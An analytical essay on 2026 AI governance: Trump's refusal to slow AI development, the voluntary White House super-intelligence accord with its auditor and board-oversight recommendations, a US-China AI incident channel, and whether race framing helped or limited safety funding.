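When Trump rejected the slowdown in September, he said the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president", according to *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026). This partly answers the authority test, because a president can do a lot to stop a company. But it gives no rule for when a president would do so, and it lasts only while that president is in office.

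Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump got the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. He had just ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four recommendations, which are internal controls that track dangerous abilities, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to review the audits and oversee repairs. Several of the companies' existing practices already matched these recommendations.

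The board committee and the auditor could give safety some authority inside each company. But the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that ignores its auditor risks only embarrassment. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such audits, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) raises the fair question of who audits the auditors, though her firm would gain if the answer were to require accredited ones.

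None of the four recommendations is a spending commitment or a rule for conflicts between speed and safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, seemed to think such a rule was unnecessary, saying at the White House that "trust and innovation are not in conflict." If he is right, the companies lose nothing by either including or omitting the rule.

The signers of the accord disagreed about its purpose. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed his law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would burden its competitors. People often make this charge against companies that ask for regulation, and sometimes it is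 true, but it also lets them avoid saying how dangerous AI is.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The accord came days after Xi Jinping visited Washington, where AI was near the top of the agenda. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes this to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start talks between their governments, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI under Trump.

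The Trump-Xi summit produced plans for communication but no limits on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments said they would establish a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. How much progress they made on the channel is less clear. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only an agreement to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other, and quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Greer may have been speaking before the governments published their lists of results.

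Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is". *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, says both men had rejected calls to slow down.

An incident channel does well on the rival test because it doesn't slow anyone down. The direct line between Washington and Moscow didn't slow the arms race either, but it was useful, and an incident channel might be too. It wouldn't make an attack less likely, but if a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war.

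Each side could also fit the talks into the race. Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the meeting because it feared Beijing was getting ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump had said in August that the United States was "way ahead of number two" (Morung Express, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). European governments, which aren't the main competitors, also said halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao.

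### More fear in the same race

Between July and November 2026, several people who think of AI as a race became more openly afraid of it. The clearest cases are Altman and Amodei, who had warned about catastrophe for years but had not called for slower development until then. Amodei still stated his view of China as firmly in his second essay as in his first.

This is evidence against the idea that the race frame stops company leaders from seeing the danger. The frame may still have an effect, because Amodei might have called for more if he hadn't feared China. Amodei says an accident and a change in the technology raised his concern. The summit and the accord followed the same events. Talk of an AI race was just as prominent in 2025 but led to neither a summit nor an accord.

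Trump gave the danger more attention, but there is no public sign that he thought catastrophe more likely. He discussed AI safety with Xi, gathered the companies to sign an accord and considered setting up a ten-person safety committee, yet he was still dismissing the predictions in September. He may simply have wanted to calm a public argument. A researcher who counted his meetings on AI safety would therefore conclude that his concern had risen, although his remarks suggest the opposite.

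### Did the race pay for safety or limit it?

One reading of this record is that race talk won money and attention for safety that it would otherwise have lacked. A Republican administration that had revoked Biden's order on AI kept his safety institute under another name, and justified interpretability research by its military value. In Britain, ministers could use the word "security" to defend their institute to voters who had never heard of alignment. On this reading, someone who wants research on controlling AI should tell a defence ministry that militaries lose wars when they can't control their systems.

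The dates count against this reading, because both institutes got their first money while "safety" was still in their names. In 2023, well before the name change, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. So race talk may have protected existing budgets. That is a smaller achievement, though a valuable one if the institutes would otherwise have closed, which nobody can know.

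The other reading is that the race made safety conditional on staying ahead. Anthropic's framework comes close to stating this as a rule, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses also let precautions depend on what competitors do. In his essays, Amodei consistently favors protecting the American lead. The White House welcomed controls that companies could run themselves and opposed those that would have caused delays. Some of this would have happened without competition from China, because companies compete with each other and few of them like regulation. Anthropic's clause applies to any competitor, and the company's closest competitors are American.

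Both readings can be right about different kinds of work. Testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and making them obey orders all help a country compete, so a government that wants to win has a reason to fund them. Delaying a release helps only with safety. Nearly everything governments and companies agreed to in 2026 helps with both safety and competition, while delays are still only in a proposed law.

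The readings imply different outcomes when the lead changes. If officials fund safety work because they fear China, the money should shrink when they feel comfortably ahead, but if they are putting off safety until the lead is secure, restraint should grow. Trump has said that America leads China "by a lot", and the following month he refused to slow down. He has not said how large a lead would be enough.
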